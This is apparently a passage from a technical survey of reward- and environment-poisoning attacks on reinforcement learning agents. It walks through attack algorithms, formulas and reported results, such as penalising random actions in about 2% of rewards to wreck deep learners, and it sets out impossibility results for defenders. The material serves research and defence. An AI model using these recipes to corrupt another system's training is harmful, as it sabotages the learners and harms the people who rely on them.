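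Since only the false reward varies in the lower level, the average over next states appears just once in its gradient. One sample is therefore enough for an estimate that is right on average, and the attacker updates the false reward by

$$\bar r\ \leftarrow\ \bar r-\alpha\big(\bar r-\bar Q(s,a)+\gamma\,\bar Q(\bar s',\pi^\dagger(\bar s'))\big)$$

where α is the step size and s̄′ is the next state that the attacker reported. If the attacker currently wants moving to be worth 10 in both states of the two-state example, the reward for moving should be 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. With a step size of 0.1, a false reward of 0 rises to 0.1.

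The upper level would again contain a product of two averages, because the ideal false reward depends on an average over next states. The attacker uses its stored false reward instead, which reflects many earlier samples. The stored reward is not quite independent of the latest sample, which has just changed it, but this effect shrinks as the step size does.

The attacker then adjusts its Q-values. When the false reward is higher than the true one, the attacker lowers the Q-value of the action taken and raises the value of the next state, because both changes reduce the false reward it needs. If a rival action violates the margin, the attacker lowers the rival's Q-value and raises the target's.

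Finally, it updates δ by comparing the value of the true next state with the average value of the possible ones. If it is giving an action too much reward and the average is higher than the true state's value, it replaces next states more often. The weight w pulls δ back towards zero.

The attacker may not need the two levels in an environment small enough for tables. Whenever the learner repeats an action in the same state, the attacker sees another independent next state, which it could use together with one it stored earlier. It could also count how often each next state occurs, as the U2 attacker does. Double sampling is harder when states are continuous and rarely recur, but then the attacker also could not keep a separate false reward for every state-action pair.

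### The maze test

Li and colleagues tested the attack on a learner that used Q-learning in a small maze. The learner lost 1 point for each move and 5 for grey cells, and earned 10 for moving down into the goal. Without an attack, the learner would start by moving right. The attacker wanted it to start by moving down, on a route through grey cells, with a margin of 1.

Averaged over five runs, the learner's Q-values for the start state converged to the values the attacker had planned, which favoured moving down by the required margin of 1. The attacker had raised the reward for moving down and lowered it for moving right. When Li and colleagues increased w, the attacker replaced fewer next states and changed the rewards more.

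The test leaves out the hardest part of attacking an unknown environment, which is getting data that covers it. At each iteration, the test environment produced one record for every action in every cell, whereas a real learner produces records only for the actions it takes in the cells it visits. U2 spends a whole phase getting learners to provide this coverage. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could find out which next states are possible by watching the learner, before or during the attack, but they did not test this. They also have not proved that the method converges, and leave this to future work.

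Another weakness is how much the attack changes the rewards. The objective counts a change to a target action's reward the same as any other, so the attacker has to keep adding to the learner's reward for moving down. Giving changes to target actions' rewards a much larger weight could bring the attack close to Rakhsha and colleagues' approach, which leaves those rewards alone. Li and colleagues do not report the total change to the rewards or compare the attack with any other.

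### The attacker's own decision problem

An attacker who tampers repeatedly makes a sequence of decisions, so it can use reinforcement learning to choose them, as Zhang and colleagues' TD3 attacker did. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) works out when such an attacker can find the best possible attack. The victim in that paper follows a fixed policy, so this is not poisoning, but it shows what changes when the victim is still learning.

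At each time step, the attacker has four opportunities to interfere. It can change the environment's state, what the victim observes, the victim's action and the reward. McMahan and colleagues define an MDP for the attacker in which each opportunity is a separate decision:

- The attacker's state is everything it has seen so far in the current time step.
- Its actions are the changes it can make at that moment without being physically impossible or too conspicuous.
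- Its reward depends on its aim. It might receive the negative of the victim's reward, or 1 point whenever the victim takes the target action.
- Its discount factor is the fourth root of the victim's, because four decisions make up one time step. If the victim's is 0.9, the attacker's is about 0.974.

The best policy in this MDP is the best attack. The MDP is fairly small. If the environment has 10 states, 10 observations, 5 actions and 2 possible rewards, the attacker's MDP has 10 + 100 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,610 states. McMahan and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can compute the best attack in polynomial time. An attacker who knows neither can learn a near-optimal attack from a polynomial number of samples by running a standard reinforcement learning algorithm during the attack. If the attacker can change rewards, both results require a finite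 number of possible rewards.

In their test, the victim crossed a ten-by-ten grid in 20 steps, earning 1 point for each step at the goal and losing 20 for each entry into lava. The attacker could interfere only in two corner regions. Without an attack, the victim scored 3. It scored −100 when the attacker falsified its observations, −160 when the attacker replaced its actions, and 0 when the attacker could move it to another cell.

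A victim in training is much harder to describe because its next action depends on everything it has learned. The attacker's state must therefore include the learner's memory as well as the current step. McMahan and colleagues extend their result to victims that remember part of their past, but the attacker's MDP grows with the number of possible histories. In the example with 10 states, 5 actions and 2 rewards, each step has 100 possible combinations, so there are 10²⁰ possible histories after ten steps. The attacker needs a shorter summary of what the learner has learned. Zhang and colleagues' attacker used the learner's table of Q-values, which an outsider usually cannot read.

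### Learning to change the environment

In *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) used the learner's current policy as the attacker's summary of the learner. Their attack, TEPA, changes the environment's dynamics, but not its rewards, at intervals during training. In their main test, the learner crosses hilly terrain, where the chance of moving to a neighbouring cell depends on the difference in height, and the attacker raises or lowers cells.

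At each interval, the attacker receives a penalty based on how far the learner's behaviour in the altered environment is from the target behaviour in the natural one. The penalty rises when the learner departs from the target behaviour and when the attacker alters the environment heavily. To calculate the penalty, the attacker must know the environment's dynamics. It practises on a stand-in learner, or proxy, and then attacks the real one.

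By the end of the learner's training, TEPA had induced the target action in 95% of the target states. Zhang and colleagues' TD3 attack on rewards reached 40%, or 85% when combined with their fast adaptive attack. The sizes of the attacks' changes can't be compared, because heights and rewards have no common scale. TEPA's changes could be large. In a maze with two goals, modelled on Ma and colleagues' second maze, the attacker raised by 0.793 the probability that certain moves would leave the learner where it was.

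The attack also worked when the learner and the proxy used different algorithms. It transferred best when the proxy used Q-learning and worst when the proxy used a Monte Carlo method, which updates the policy only after each episode. Xu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to exploration and recommend a proxy that explores widely.

### Attacking without knowing the dynamics

*Spiking Pitch Black*, the tested attack on repeated learners from an earlier section, does not require the attacker to know the dynamics. Xu and colleagues' attacker sees only the learner's states and actions, which it compresses into a short list of numbers, z. The z computed from one trajectory has to help predict a different trajectory from the same stage of learning, so it must capture the learner's policy and the dynamics, not the details of a single run.

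The attacker's state is this summary plus the current settings of the environment, and its action is a change to those settings. It tries to minimise the total discounted cost, where the cost at each stage is

$$c=(1-\omega)\left(1-\frac{z\cdot z^*}{\|z\|\,\|z^*\|}\right)+\omega\,\frac{\|e-e_0\|}{\|e_{\text{limit}}-e_0\|}$$

Here z* summarises examples of the target behaviour, e lists the current settings, e₀ lists the natural ones, and e_limit is the furthest the attacker can move them. The weight ω (omega) sets how much the attacker cares about keeping its changes small.

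After practising on a Q-learning proxy in the hilly terrain, the attacker got learners using Q-learning or Sarsa, a similar algorithm, to adopt the target policy within 500 episodes. In the same number of episodes, a Monte Carlo learner adopted the target action in 80% of the target states. Raising ω from 0 to 0.5 reduced the total change to the terrain by about a quarter, but the attack took longer to learn, with about 800 practice runs at 0.5 compared with about 300 at 0.1. Xu and colleagues report that learning the attack took about 23 hours on one graphics processor.

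Xu and colleagues also tested the attack in LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft learns to land between two flags. The attacker wanted the craft to hover near the right-hand flag instead, and could change the wind every 80 episodes. A deep Q-network learner hovered as the attacker intended after two changes, and a learner using PPO, another standard algorithm, did so after three. Vanilla policy gradient, which learns more slowly, needed ten changes. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the attacker's own summaries of the learned and target behaviour were at least 90% similar, so the test was not independent. However, they report that the deep Q-network and PPO learners also behaved as the attacker wanted in the natural environment.

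Li and colleagues object that *Spiking Pitch Black* gives no workable way to alter the environment's settings. Changing the wind or the height of the ground is easy in a simulator, but few attackers could do it around a real robot. Xu, Wang and colleagues, however, point out that some robots compute their rewards from internal sensors that an outsider cannot reach. Li and colleagues' attack would not work on those robots unless the attacker got inside the system.

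### Observation and practice

| Attack | What the attacker must observe | What it must know beforehand | Practice before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | States, actions, rewards and next states | Possible next states, discount factor | None |
| McMahan and colleagues, environment unknown | States, observations, actions and rewards | Which changes it can make | Many episodes against the same fixed policy |
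| TEPA | The learner's policy, or states and actions to infer it from | The dynamics | Repeated training runs on a proxy |
| *Spiking Pitch Black* | States and actions | Examples of the target behaviour | About 300 to 800 training runs |

Li and colleagues' attacker needs no practice because it has a formula for improving its plan. However, it experiments on the real victim, and the false rewards it sends at first may be far from the ones it settles on. The attacker in *Spiking Pitch Black* can practise on proxies, but those proxies must learn in the same environment as the victim. If the attacker has its own copy of that environment, the environment is unknown only in the sense that nobody has written down its transition probabilities. Without one, the attacker must disrupt hundreds of real training runs before it has a reliable attack.

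It also needs examples of the target behaviour. For LunarLander, Xu and colleagues produced them by training an agent with specially designed rewards, which again requires a copy of the simulator.

### Later attacks, and learners that suspect one

Later work extends these ideas to other kinds of learner. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists versions of environment poisoning for groups of learners and for federated learning, in which separate machines train a shared model. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) studies a two-level attack on a learner's own model of the dynamics. Small errors in that model can build up when the learner plans many steps ahead.

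Most of the attacks in this section assume that the learner does not suspect an attack. A learned attack may stop working if the learner adapts to it. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains the attacker and learner together as a defence. In one example, the attacker raised the reward at a goal from 2 to 3, and the learner ignored that change after the next round of training.

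*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) presents an attack on a learner that knows the attacker's whole strategy. Such a learner can often undo a fixed change to the dynamics by working backwards, so the attacker chooses the change at random before training and never adapts it. Suppose two environments are equally likely to be the real one. The attacker tosses a coin to decide which one the learner trains in, so the learner cannot tell from the training data which is real.

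Lu and colleagues prove that the learner's expected loss is at least

$$\varepsilon\,P_e$$

where P_e is the lowest possible probability of guessing the real environment wrongly, and ε is now the least that the learner loses by using any policy other than the best one. With two equally likely environments and a coin toss, P_e is ½. In a three-state example, even the best compromise between the two environments lost 44.3% of the achievable value.

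The coin toss matters only because it makes the training data independent of which environment is real. Always training the learner in the same one of the two environments would reveal just as little.

Lu and colleagues also suggest a version that requires no knowledge of the dynamics. The attacker shuffles the names of the states at random and uses the shuffled names throughout training. But this hides the real dynamics only if nothing else identifies the states. In their test of this version, rewards ranged from 1.0 to 1.3 in one state, 2.0 to 2.3 in another and 3.0 to 3.3 in the third. The attacker left the rewards intact, so a learner that knew these ranges could have worked out from them which state it was really in.

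## How well do these attacks work against deep reinforcement learning?

In simulation, an attacker who knows neither the environment's dynamics nor the learning algorithm can ruin some deep learners by changing 1% or 2% of their rewards. The changes are very large, and the attacks fail against other learners and on other tasks. In one of the two main approaches researchers have tried, the attacker predicts how each change would affect the learner's next update. In the other, the attacker applies a fixed penalty to certain actions and learns nothing during training. In one direct comparison, the fixed penalty did more damage and took about a fiftieth of the computing time.

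### Which updates to poison

Sun and colleagues designed the predictive attack, VA2C-P (Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison), for policy-gradient learners. Their policy is a neural network that gives each action a probability. These learners collect a batch of experience, adjust the network to make actions followed by high rewards more likely, and repeat with a new batch. The attacker intercepts each batch before the update and can change its rewards, states or actions. It can poison only a limited number of batches, and the typical size of the changes within a batch is also limited. Sun and colleagues call this second limit the attacker's power.

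Since the attacker cannot plan for batches that do not exist yet, VA2C-P splits the problem into two decisions: when to attack and how.

The same amount of tampering affects some updates more than others. Sun and colleagues measure this with the stability radius, the least power that noticeably changes the policy an update produces:

$$\phi_\delta=\inf\Big\{\epsilon:\ \text{a change of size at most }\epsilon\text{ gives }\max_s d\big(\pi'(\cdot\mid s),\,\check\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big)>\delta\Big\}$$

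Here π′ is the policy after a clean update, π̌′ is the policy after a poisoned one, d measures the distance between their action probabilities in state s, and δ is the threshold for a noticeable change. An update with a small radius is vulnerable.

They also proved that poisoning below this radius can do only limited harm. Let A be the most by which any single action is better or worse than the policy's average in the same state. In a slightly simplified form, the new policy's expected total reward falls by at most

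$$\frac{4\delta^2\gamma A}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2\delta A}{1-\gamma}$$

With the discount factor of 0.99 that they used in their experiments and A equal to 1 point, the limit is about 6 points when δ is 0.01 and 416 points when δ is 0.1. This limit covers a single update, so it is little assurance for a training run with a thousand updates.

For each batch, the attacker prepares the best poison it can find, estimates how far that poison would move the policy, and compares the estimate with those for earlier batches. It does this instead of calculating the radius itself. If it has 100 attacks left and 400 updates to go, it attacks when the estimate is in the top quarter.

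### How to change the data

To choose the poison, the attacker needs to know which actions are good for the learner. It trains its own value network, the adversarial critic, on the true rewards before it falsifies them. If the learner also has a value network, it has to train that network on the false rewards, so the attacker's estimates are better.

The attacker then looks for changes to the batch that minimise the average of

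$$\frac{\check\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,\big(G-\tilde V(s)\big)$$

where π is the current policy, G is the true discounted reward that followed the action, and Ṽ(s) is the critic's estimate of the state's value. The fraction shows how much more likely the poisoned update would make the action. Suppose the learner picks two actions equally often, and one turned out 3 points better than expected and the other 3 points worse. A poisoned update that moves their probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6 gives an average of (0.8 × 3 − 1.2 × 3)/2 = −0.6, so it is a step in the direction the attacker wants.

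G includes later rewards, so the attacker judges an action by more than its immediate reward, but it plans only one update ahead. Sun and colleagues proved that a series of these greedy attacks stays within the attacker's limits, but not that it is the most harmful series possible.

The search can take a lot of computation. For the simplest policy-gradient learner, a formula gives the effect of each reward on the next policy. For more complicated learners, such as PPO, the attacker estimates this effect by changing one reward slightly and simulating the learner's update, then repeats this for every reward in the batch. With a batch of 1,000 rewards, each step of the search therefore needs about 1,000 simulated updates.

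### Imitating a hidden learner

An attacker who can read the learner's parameters copies them before simulating an update. Otherwise, the attacker trains an imitation policy, updating it after each batch with the same data the learner received, whether clean or poisoned. The attacker hopes that poison designed for the imitation will also work on the learner.

The attacker can imitate the learner only if it knows the learner's algorithm, because it has to apply the same update rule. In their appendix, Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who knows only the learner's experience, but even the black-box version of VA2C-P requires the attacker to know the algorithm as well, though not the learner's parameters or the environment.

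### What the tests of VA2C-P found

Sun and colleagues tested VA2C-P on four policy-gradient algorithms (vanilla policy gradient, A2C, ACKTR and PPO) and five simulated tasks from the Gym collection: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and controlling three kinds of walking or hopping robot. They averaged the results over ten random seeds. The learners' policy networks were small, with two layers of 64 units each.

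They compared VA2C-P with two simpler attacks. One poisoned the rewards of randomly chosen batches in a random direction. The other also chose batches at random but used the adversarial critic to decide how to change the rewards. Both attacks that used the critic lowered the learners' rewards more than the fully random attack did. VA2C-P, which also chooses when to attack, lowered them more than the critic-based attack with random timing in almost every case.

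Random poisoning often had little effect and sometimes helped the learner. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty of the environment, which can make short-sighted tampering backfire. Random changes also tend to cancel out over many batches, so they don't consistently push the learner toward a bad action.

In most tests, the attacker could read the learner's parameters. The attack still worked when the parameters were hidden, but did less damage. An attacker with access to rewards, states and actions did better by changing whichever was most vulnerable at each update than by always changing the same one.

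Sun and colleagues also tried to make learners always go right in the pole-balancing and landing tasks. VA2C-P succeeded by changing rewards, states or actions. An earlier attack, which nudges each state until the learner rates the target action highest, mostly failed. It was designed for deep Q-networks, which nearly always take the highest-rated action. A policy-gradient learner chooses at random according to its probabilities, so if an attacker raises the target action's probability to 51%, the learner still takes other actions 49% of the time.

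### Penalising actions at random

Xu, Zeng and Singh argue that few attackers know the learner's algorithm or have the computing power to simulate it. They add that some learners update after every step, which leaves no time to alter a whole batch. Their attacker knows only which states and actions are possible. It sees each state, action and reward as it occurs, cannot store and learn from past data, and may change only the reward. It tries to make the learner perform as badly as possible.

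As in Rakhsha and colleagues' attack, the attacker chooses a false reward function in advance and does not change it. The attacker can then predict the learner's final policy by knowing how well the learner usually learns. This prediction assumes that, with high probability, the learner finds a policy close to the best one and its actions during training are on average within a small distance δ of the best policy's actions.

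Tabular algorithms often have a similar proven guarantee, but Xu and colleagues have to assume one for deep learners. They also treat δ as a fixed number. With finitely many actions, if δ is 2% and the learner fails to learn properly 1% of the time, the attacker needs to change at most about 3% of the rewards. This share does not shrink as training goes on, whereas the average amount of tampering needed to attack a no-regret learner falls towards zero.

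They compare three rules for changing rewards:

- The uniform attack adds or subtracts a fixed amount at random moments, whatever the learner does.
- The action-evasion attack picks one action at random in each state and penalises the learner for choosing it.
- The action-inducing attack also picks one action at random in each state, but penalises the learner for choosing any other.

Xu and colleagues proved that the uniform attack doesn't help the attacker if all episodes have the same length, because it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. If longer episodes earn more, as in pole balancing, increasing randomly chosen rewards even makes good policies look better.

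The action-evasion attack works when a task has steps where a wrong action makes the learner fail. For example, a maze might have ten crossroads, each with four directions, only one of which leads to the exit. If the attacker forbids one direction at random at each crossroads, the chance that it blocks the correct direction at least once is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The attack works less well in an open space, where the learner can take a slightly longer route. The action-inducing attack still works there, because a learner that follows a random direction at every point will rarely reach the exit.

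### Few changes, but large ones

Xu and colleagues tested these attacks on eight tasks and six algorithms. Two versions of the deep Q-network learned four tasks with a finite set of actions, while DDPG, TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC) and PPO controlled four simulated robots. In most tests, the attacker could change between 0.5% and 20% of the rewards. Each result is the true score of the best policy the learner found at any point in training, averaged over ten runs. This is a hard test for the attacker, because a learner that sees false rewards might not recognise its best policy.

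The table gives their scores for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Without an attack, SAC scored 3,496 and TD3 scored 3,502.

| Learner | Attack | 0.5% of rewards changed | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Uniform | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC | Action evasion | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC | Action inducing | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3 | Uniform | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3 | Action evasion | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
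| TD3 | Action inducing | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

Action evasion reduced both learners' scores by more than 98% when the attacker could change 2% of the rewards. The action-inducing attack was less consistent and did less damage at 2% than at 1%. But in MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, it beat action evasion against a deep Q-network. Both attacks were weak against one deep Q-network in the spacecraft task, and Xu and colleagues suggest that their assumptions about the learner may not hold there.

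The percentages don't show how much each reward was changed. On Hopper, the penalty was 25 points, while a good policy earns about 3.5 points per step. A typical penalised reward would fall from about 3.5 to −21.5, which a simple check for unusual values would catch. But changing 2% of the rewards by 25 points is an average change of only 0.5 points per step. The attacker also needs to know roughly how large the rewards are to choose a suitable penalty. The researchers set their penalties using the highest and lowest scores possible in each task.

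Reversing the sign of every reward would make the worst policy look best, but the attacker would have to intervene at every step. When Xu and colleagues limited the attacker to reversing 1% of the rewards, TD3 still scored 3,157 on Hopper and SAC scored 3,521, slightly more than without an attack.

An attacker who already has a good policy can forbid the action that policy would take in each state, instead of a random one. This usually worked much better, but it requires prior access to the environment or to a trained agent.

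### A direct comparison

Xu and colleagues also compared action evasion with the black-box version of VA2C-P, using Sun and colleagues' code and limits. They trained PPO to control Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot. Without an attack, PPO averaged 30.07 points per episode during training. VA2C-P reduced this to 25.49 and action evasion to 14.75. When the attacker could forbid an expert policy's actions, the average was −2.16. Computing the attacks took 7,049.5 seconds for VA2C-P and 135.7 seconds for action evasion.

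This evidence covers only one learner and one task, both chosen by the people who designed one of the attacks. The limits on the attacker were also very loose. It could poison every batch and change the reward in a typical step by 1 point, while the unattacked learner earned only about 0.03 points per step. Choosing when to attack gives VA2C-P no advantage if it can attack every time.

### Imposing a chosen policy

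Xu and Singh use a similar rule to make a deep learner adopt a target policy. They call it the adaptive target attack, although it does not adapt to the learner's progress. The attacker replaces the true reward with

$$\hat R(s,a)=R(s,a)-\Delta\cdot d\big(a,\pi^\dagger(s)\big)$$

where Δ is the largest penalty and d is the distance between the learner's action and the target action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the possible steering angles span 180 degrees, the learner is 36 degrees away from the target and Δ is 50, then the distance is 0.2 and the penalty is 10 points. For a finite list of actions, the distance is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other.

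In that case, the formula is the action-inducing attack with a chosen policy instead of a random one. Xu and colleagues list the inability to impose a target policy as a limitation of their attacks, but this attack only needed a different choice of policy to impose one. The formula is also the penalty from the earlier work on known environments, except that the attacker has to guess how large to make it.

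How large the penalty must be depends on what the learner would gain by departing from the target. Let D be the total distance from the target actions that a rival policy accumulates in an average episode. The attacker needs

$$\Delta\cdot D>\text{rival's true value}-\text{target's true value}$$

for every rival. A policy that earns 30 points more than the target and accumulates a distance of 2 requires a Δ above 15. An attacker who does not know the environment cannot check this.

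Xu and Singh proved that if the target is the best policy under the false rewards and the learner copes with them as assumed, the learner's actions stay close to the target's on average and the total change to the rewards stays correspondingly small. They also proved that, among all false reward functions that differ from the true one by at most Δ times the distance from the target action, theirs gives the target the largest possible lead over every other policy. This is because it leaves the target's rewards alone and lowers every other reward as far as the limit allows. However, the lead may not be positive, and an attack outside this group might need less total change to the rewards.

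### How closely the learners followed the target

The main tests used a deep Q-network on MountainCar and TD3 on HalfCheetah, a running robot. Other tests covered four more tasks. The target policies were random, mediocre or expert. An attacker might choose an expert target because it wants the learner to adopt a specific habit of that policy. Xu and Singh averaged the distance between the learner's actions and the target actions over all of training, and repeated each test ten times. The table shows some of the results.

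| Task | Learner | Target | Distance without attack | Distance with attack | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Deep Q-network | Random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot | Deep Q-network | Expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole | Deep Q-network | Random | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| CartPole | Deep Q-network | Expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper | DDPG | Random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
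| Hopper | DDPG | Expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d | SAC | Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Walker2d | SAC | Expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

The attack always brought the learner closer to the target, but not always very close. In Acrobot and CartPole, the distance is the share of steps on which the learner chose a different action from the target. In CartPole, the learner still differed from the expert it was meant to copy on about a quarter of steps. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the average distance was 0.30, not far below the roughly 0.4 between two actions picked at random. These averages include early training, when the learner has had little time to respond to the attack.

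Expert target policies were harder to impose than random ones in all four tasks. In the two robot tasks, one possible reason is that a robot following a random policy soon falls over, which ends the episode, so the learner has to imitate that policy in only a few situations.

The changes to the rewards could also be large. The Walker2d expert scored 4,622 over episodes of up to 1,000 steps, or about 4.6 points per step in a full episode. The attack changed the rewards by an average of 9.0 points per step, about twice what the expert earned.

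Some attacks kept working after the attacker had to stop changing rewards. Xu and Singh limited the total change the attacker could make. If the limit was only slightly too low, the learner went on choosing mostly target actions, because it rarely tried the alternatives and so took a long time to discover their true rewards. A rival attack, which also added a bonus to each target action, did worse. In one MountainCar test, it could change each reward by 3 points, but the limit on total change averaged only 0.3 points per step, so it had to stop after a tenth of the training. The learner then received true rewards for the target actions it was taking and corrected its mistake sooner than under the first attack.

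Xu and Singh's attack and VA2C-P did about equally well in Swimmer, where the goal was to make PPO always choose the same action. Only VA2C-P had access to the learner's parameters in this test, but Xu and Singh's attack again ran about 50 times faster.

### Does the attacker learn anything?

Yang and colleagues list VA2C-P and Xu, Zeng and Singh's attacks among those in which the attacker must learn from interaction. That describes VA2C-P well, since its attacker learns the value of the learner's behaviour, records how vulnerable past updates were and, if necessary, trains an imitation policy. It never estimates the transition probabilities, because the true rewards in each batch already show how the learner's actions turned out.

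The attackers in the two later papers learn nothing during training. They can ignore the environment because the learner explores it for them and finds the best policy under the false rewards. But this means they cannot tell whether the penalty is large enough, or how bad a randomly chosen policy will be.

Neither approach has the guarantees that hold in the tabular setting. A deep learner may fail to find the best policy even on clean data, so an attacker cannot be sure that it will find the target policy on poisoned data.

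### Newer learners and newer tests

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *When Critics Disagree*, also study when to attack. Their learner uses SAC to control a radio transmitter's power and a panel that reflects the signal around an obstacle. The learner's reward is the data rate. SAC trains two value networks, called critics, whose estimates differ most when the learner is uncertain. If the gap between the estimates is larger than in three quarters of the last 200 steps, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward with a set probability. When that probability is one half, the attacker changes about one reward in eight.

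This can replace VA2C-P's simulated updates and takes less computation, but the attacker must be able to read the critics' outputs. Over ten seeds, the attack lowered the data rate more than two other attacks, one that ran on a fixed schedule and one that struck when the learner was exploring most. The fixed schedule is a weak baseline because the task has no episodes, so penalties that ignore the learner's behaviour lower every policy's average reward equally. Xu and colleagues proved that a uniform attack is useless in this case.

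*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes another attack on a wireless system. The attacker reverses the sign of the reward, or multiplies it by a number below 1, whenever the learner's recent rewards are high. This makes good behaviour look less worthwhile, which shrinking every reward equally would not do. The attacker knows both the environment and the algorithm.

In one example from *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, a trained attacker concentrated its false rewards on states near the goal, whereas fixed penalties for a wrong action are the same at any distance from the goal.

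Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, which covered Xu and Singh's attack and two of their own on HalfCheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum. The target behaviors included running backwards and climbing the wrong hill. For each task, a neural network first learned features in which rewards and dynamics are approximately linear. Because this training is partly random, repeated runs on the same task produced different features. The researchers then used the convex test described earlier to predict which versions of each task an attacker could poison with small changes.

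They collected 100 versions that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust, and trained learners on them for up to 20,000 episodes. In the vulnerable versions, the learner adopted the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. In the robust versions, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases, and the attacker usually could not reduce the rate at which it changed rewards.

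Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that these results, which apply to the learned versions of the tasks, may not hold for the original ones. In their plots, they measure how similar two policies are by comparing network weights, although networks with different weights can behave alike. Still, the prediction was right in most cases, and it differed between versions of the same task. Whether an attack succeeds may therefore depend on which features a network learns, as well as on the task and the algorithm.

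## When is poisoning impossible, and what can a defender guarantee?

An attacker who can report any reward, however low, can impose any policy on an efficient tabular learner without knowing the environment. If rewards must stay within a fixed range, even an attacker who knows the environment perfectly cannot impose some policies. Defenders can guarantee a minimum performance on poisoned data, but they usually have to assume a limit on the attack, and they can certify only against small attacks.

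### What a fixed reward range rules out

Rangi and colleagues study an attacker who sits between the learner and the environment and can change rewards, actions or both. Genuine and false rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The attacker may interfere only when the learner doesn't follow the target policy, since the total amount of tampering would otherwise grow in proportion to training time.

The counterexample has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Staying earns 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, and moving earns 1 in either state. Each episode has two steps, and the attacker wants the learner to always stay. A learner that starts in A and stays twice earns 0.5. If it moves to B and then stays, it earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The attacker can reduce the reward for moving to 0, but it can't change the 0.6, because staying is the target action. Moving to B and then staying still appears to earn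 0.6, which is more than 0.5, so the learner does better to move.

An attacker who can only replace actions also fails. The only replacement for moving is staying, which keeps the learner in A and earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The target policy earns the same amount, so the attack doesn't make it the better choice. Knowing the environment doesn't help the attacker in either case.

An attacker that can change both rewards and actions succeeds without knowing anything about the environment. Whenever the learner chooses to move, the attacker makes it stay and reports a reward of 0. The learner ends up where the target action would have taken it, but without that action's reward. In A, the learner therefore loses 0.25 points each time it chooses to move, so a learner with a regret of 1,000 does so at most 4,000 times. The attack requires every target action to have a positive average reward, because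 otherwise a false reward of 0 could only tie with the target action's reward.

Without a limit on false rewards, the attacker doesn't need to replace actions. Once the attacker knows the average rewards, Rangi and colleagues' penalty for moving from A on the first step, with a margin of 0.1, is 0.25 − 0.1 − 0.75 = −0.6. With this penalty, moving and then staying appears to earn 0, compared with 0.5 for staying twice.

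| What the attacker can change | False rewards between 0 and 1 | No limit on false rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | Some targets are impossible | Every target is possible, at a cost of about √T |
| Actions only | Some targets are impossible | The same, since the attacker reports no false rewards |
| Rewards and actions | Every target with positive rewards is possible, at a cost of about √T | Changing rewards is enough |

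T is the number of episodes, and these amounts of manipulation hold if the learner's regret also grows roughly as √T. In the unlimited case, an attacker who doesn't know the environment needs only √(log T) times as much manipulation as one who does.

Rangi and colleagues also argue that no attack can succeed against every learner with total changes much smaller than √T, where T is the number of episodes. Their example is the algorithm BARBAR-RL, whose regret is roughly √T + C² when the attacker's changes total C. Ignoring constants, its regret over a million episodes is about 11,000 when C is 100, but about a million when C is 1,000. An attacker who wants to control this learner therefore has to make changes totaling at least about √T.

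### Why other attacks succeed

The successful attacks in earlier sections avoid these limits in different ways. Ma and colleagues' attacker can edit the target action's rewards. In the counterexample, it could lower the reward for moving to 0 and raise the reward for staying in A by slightly more than 0.05, so that staying twice earns more than 0.6. An attacker editing a dataset makes this change once, but an online attacker would have to keep raising the reward for staying, adding more than 100,000 points over a million episodes.

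Rakhsha and colleagues' attackers do not change the target's rewards but can lower the others without limit. Any reward below −0.1 for moving from A would be low enough here. Liu and Lai's attacker can only replace actions, and their theorem excludes targets that use the worst action in any state. They warn that without this restriction the attack may fail, or the number of actions the attacker must replace may grow in proportion to training time.

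The attacker can also get around the limit if every episode starts in A. A learner that always stays never reaches B, so the attacker could report a reward of 0 for staying in B and would rarely have to do so in the long run. Moving first would then earn nothing. Rangi and colleagues' rule forbids this because staying is also the target action in B, but a real attacker need not follow it.

The negative result suggests clipping rewards to their genuine range as an easy precaution. In the two-state example from earlier sections, staying earns 1 and moving earns 0, and the attacker wants the learner to move. If the attacker leaves the target's rewards alone, it must push the reward for staying below 0, which clipping prevents. But clipping does not protect against every target. If staying in B earned 0.4 in the counterexample, a false reward of 0 for moving would be enough. Limits on the size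 of each change, such as Zhang and colleagues' threshold for Q-learning, also make some attacks impossible.

### When the learner's features protect it

A learner that generalises can be hard to poison even without a limit on each reward. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' test asks how large a margin ε the attacker can create while leaving the target's own rewards alone:

$$\varepsilon^*=\max_{\varepsilon,\,\hat r}\ \varepsilon$$

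subject to

$$\hat Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ \hat Q(s,a)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s)$$

$$\hat r(s,\pi^\dagger(s))=r(s,\pi^\dagger(s))$$

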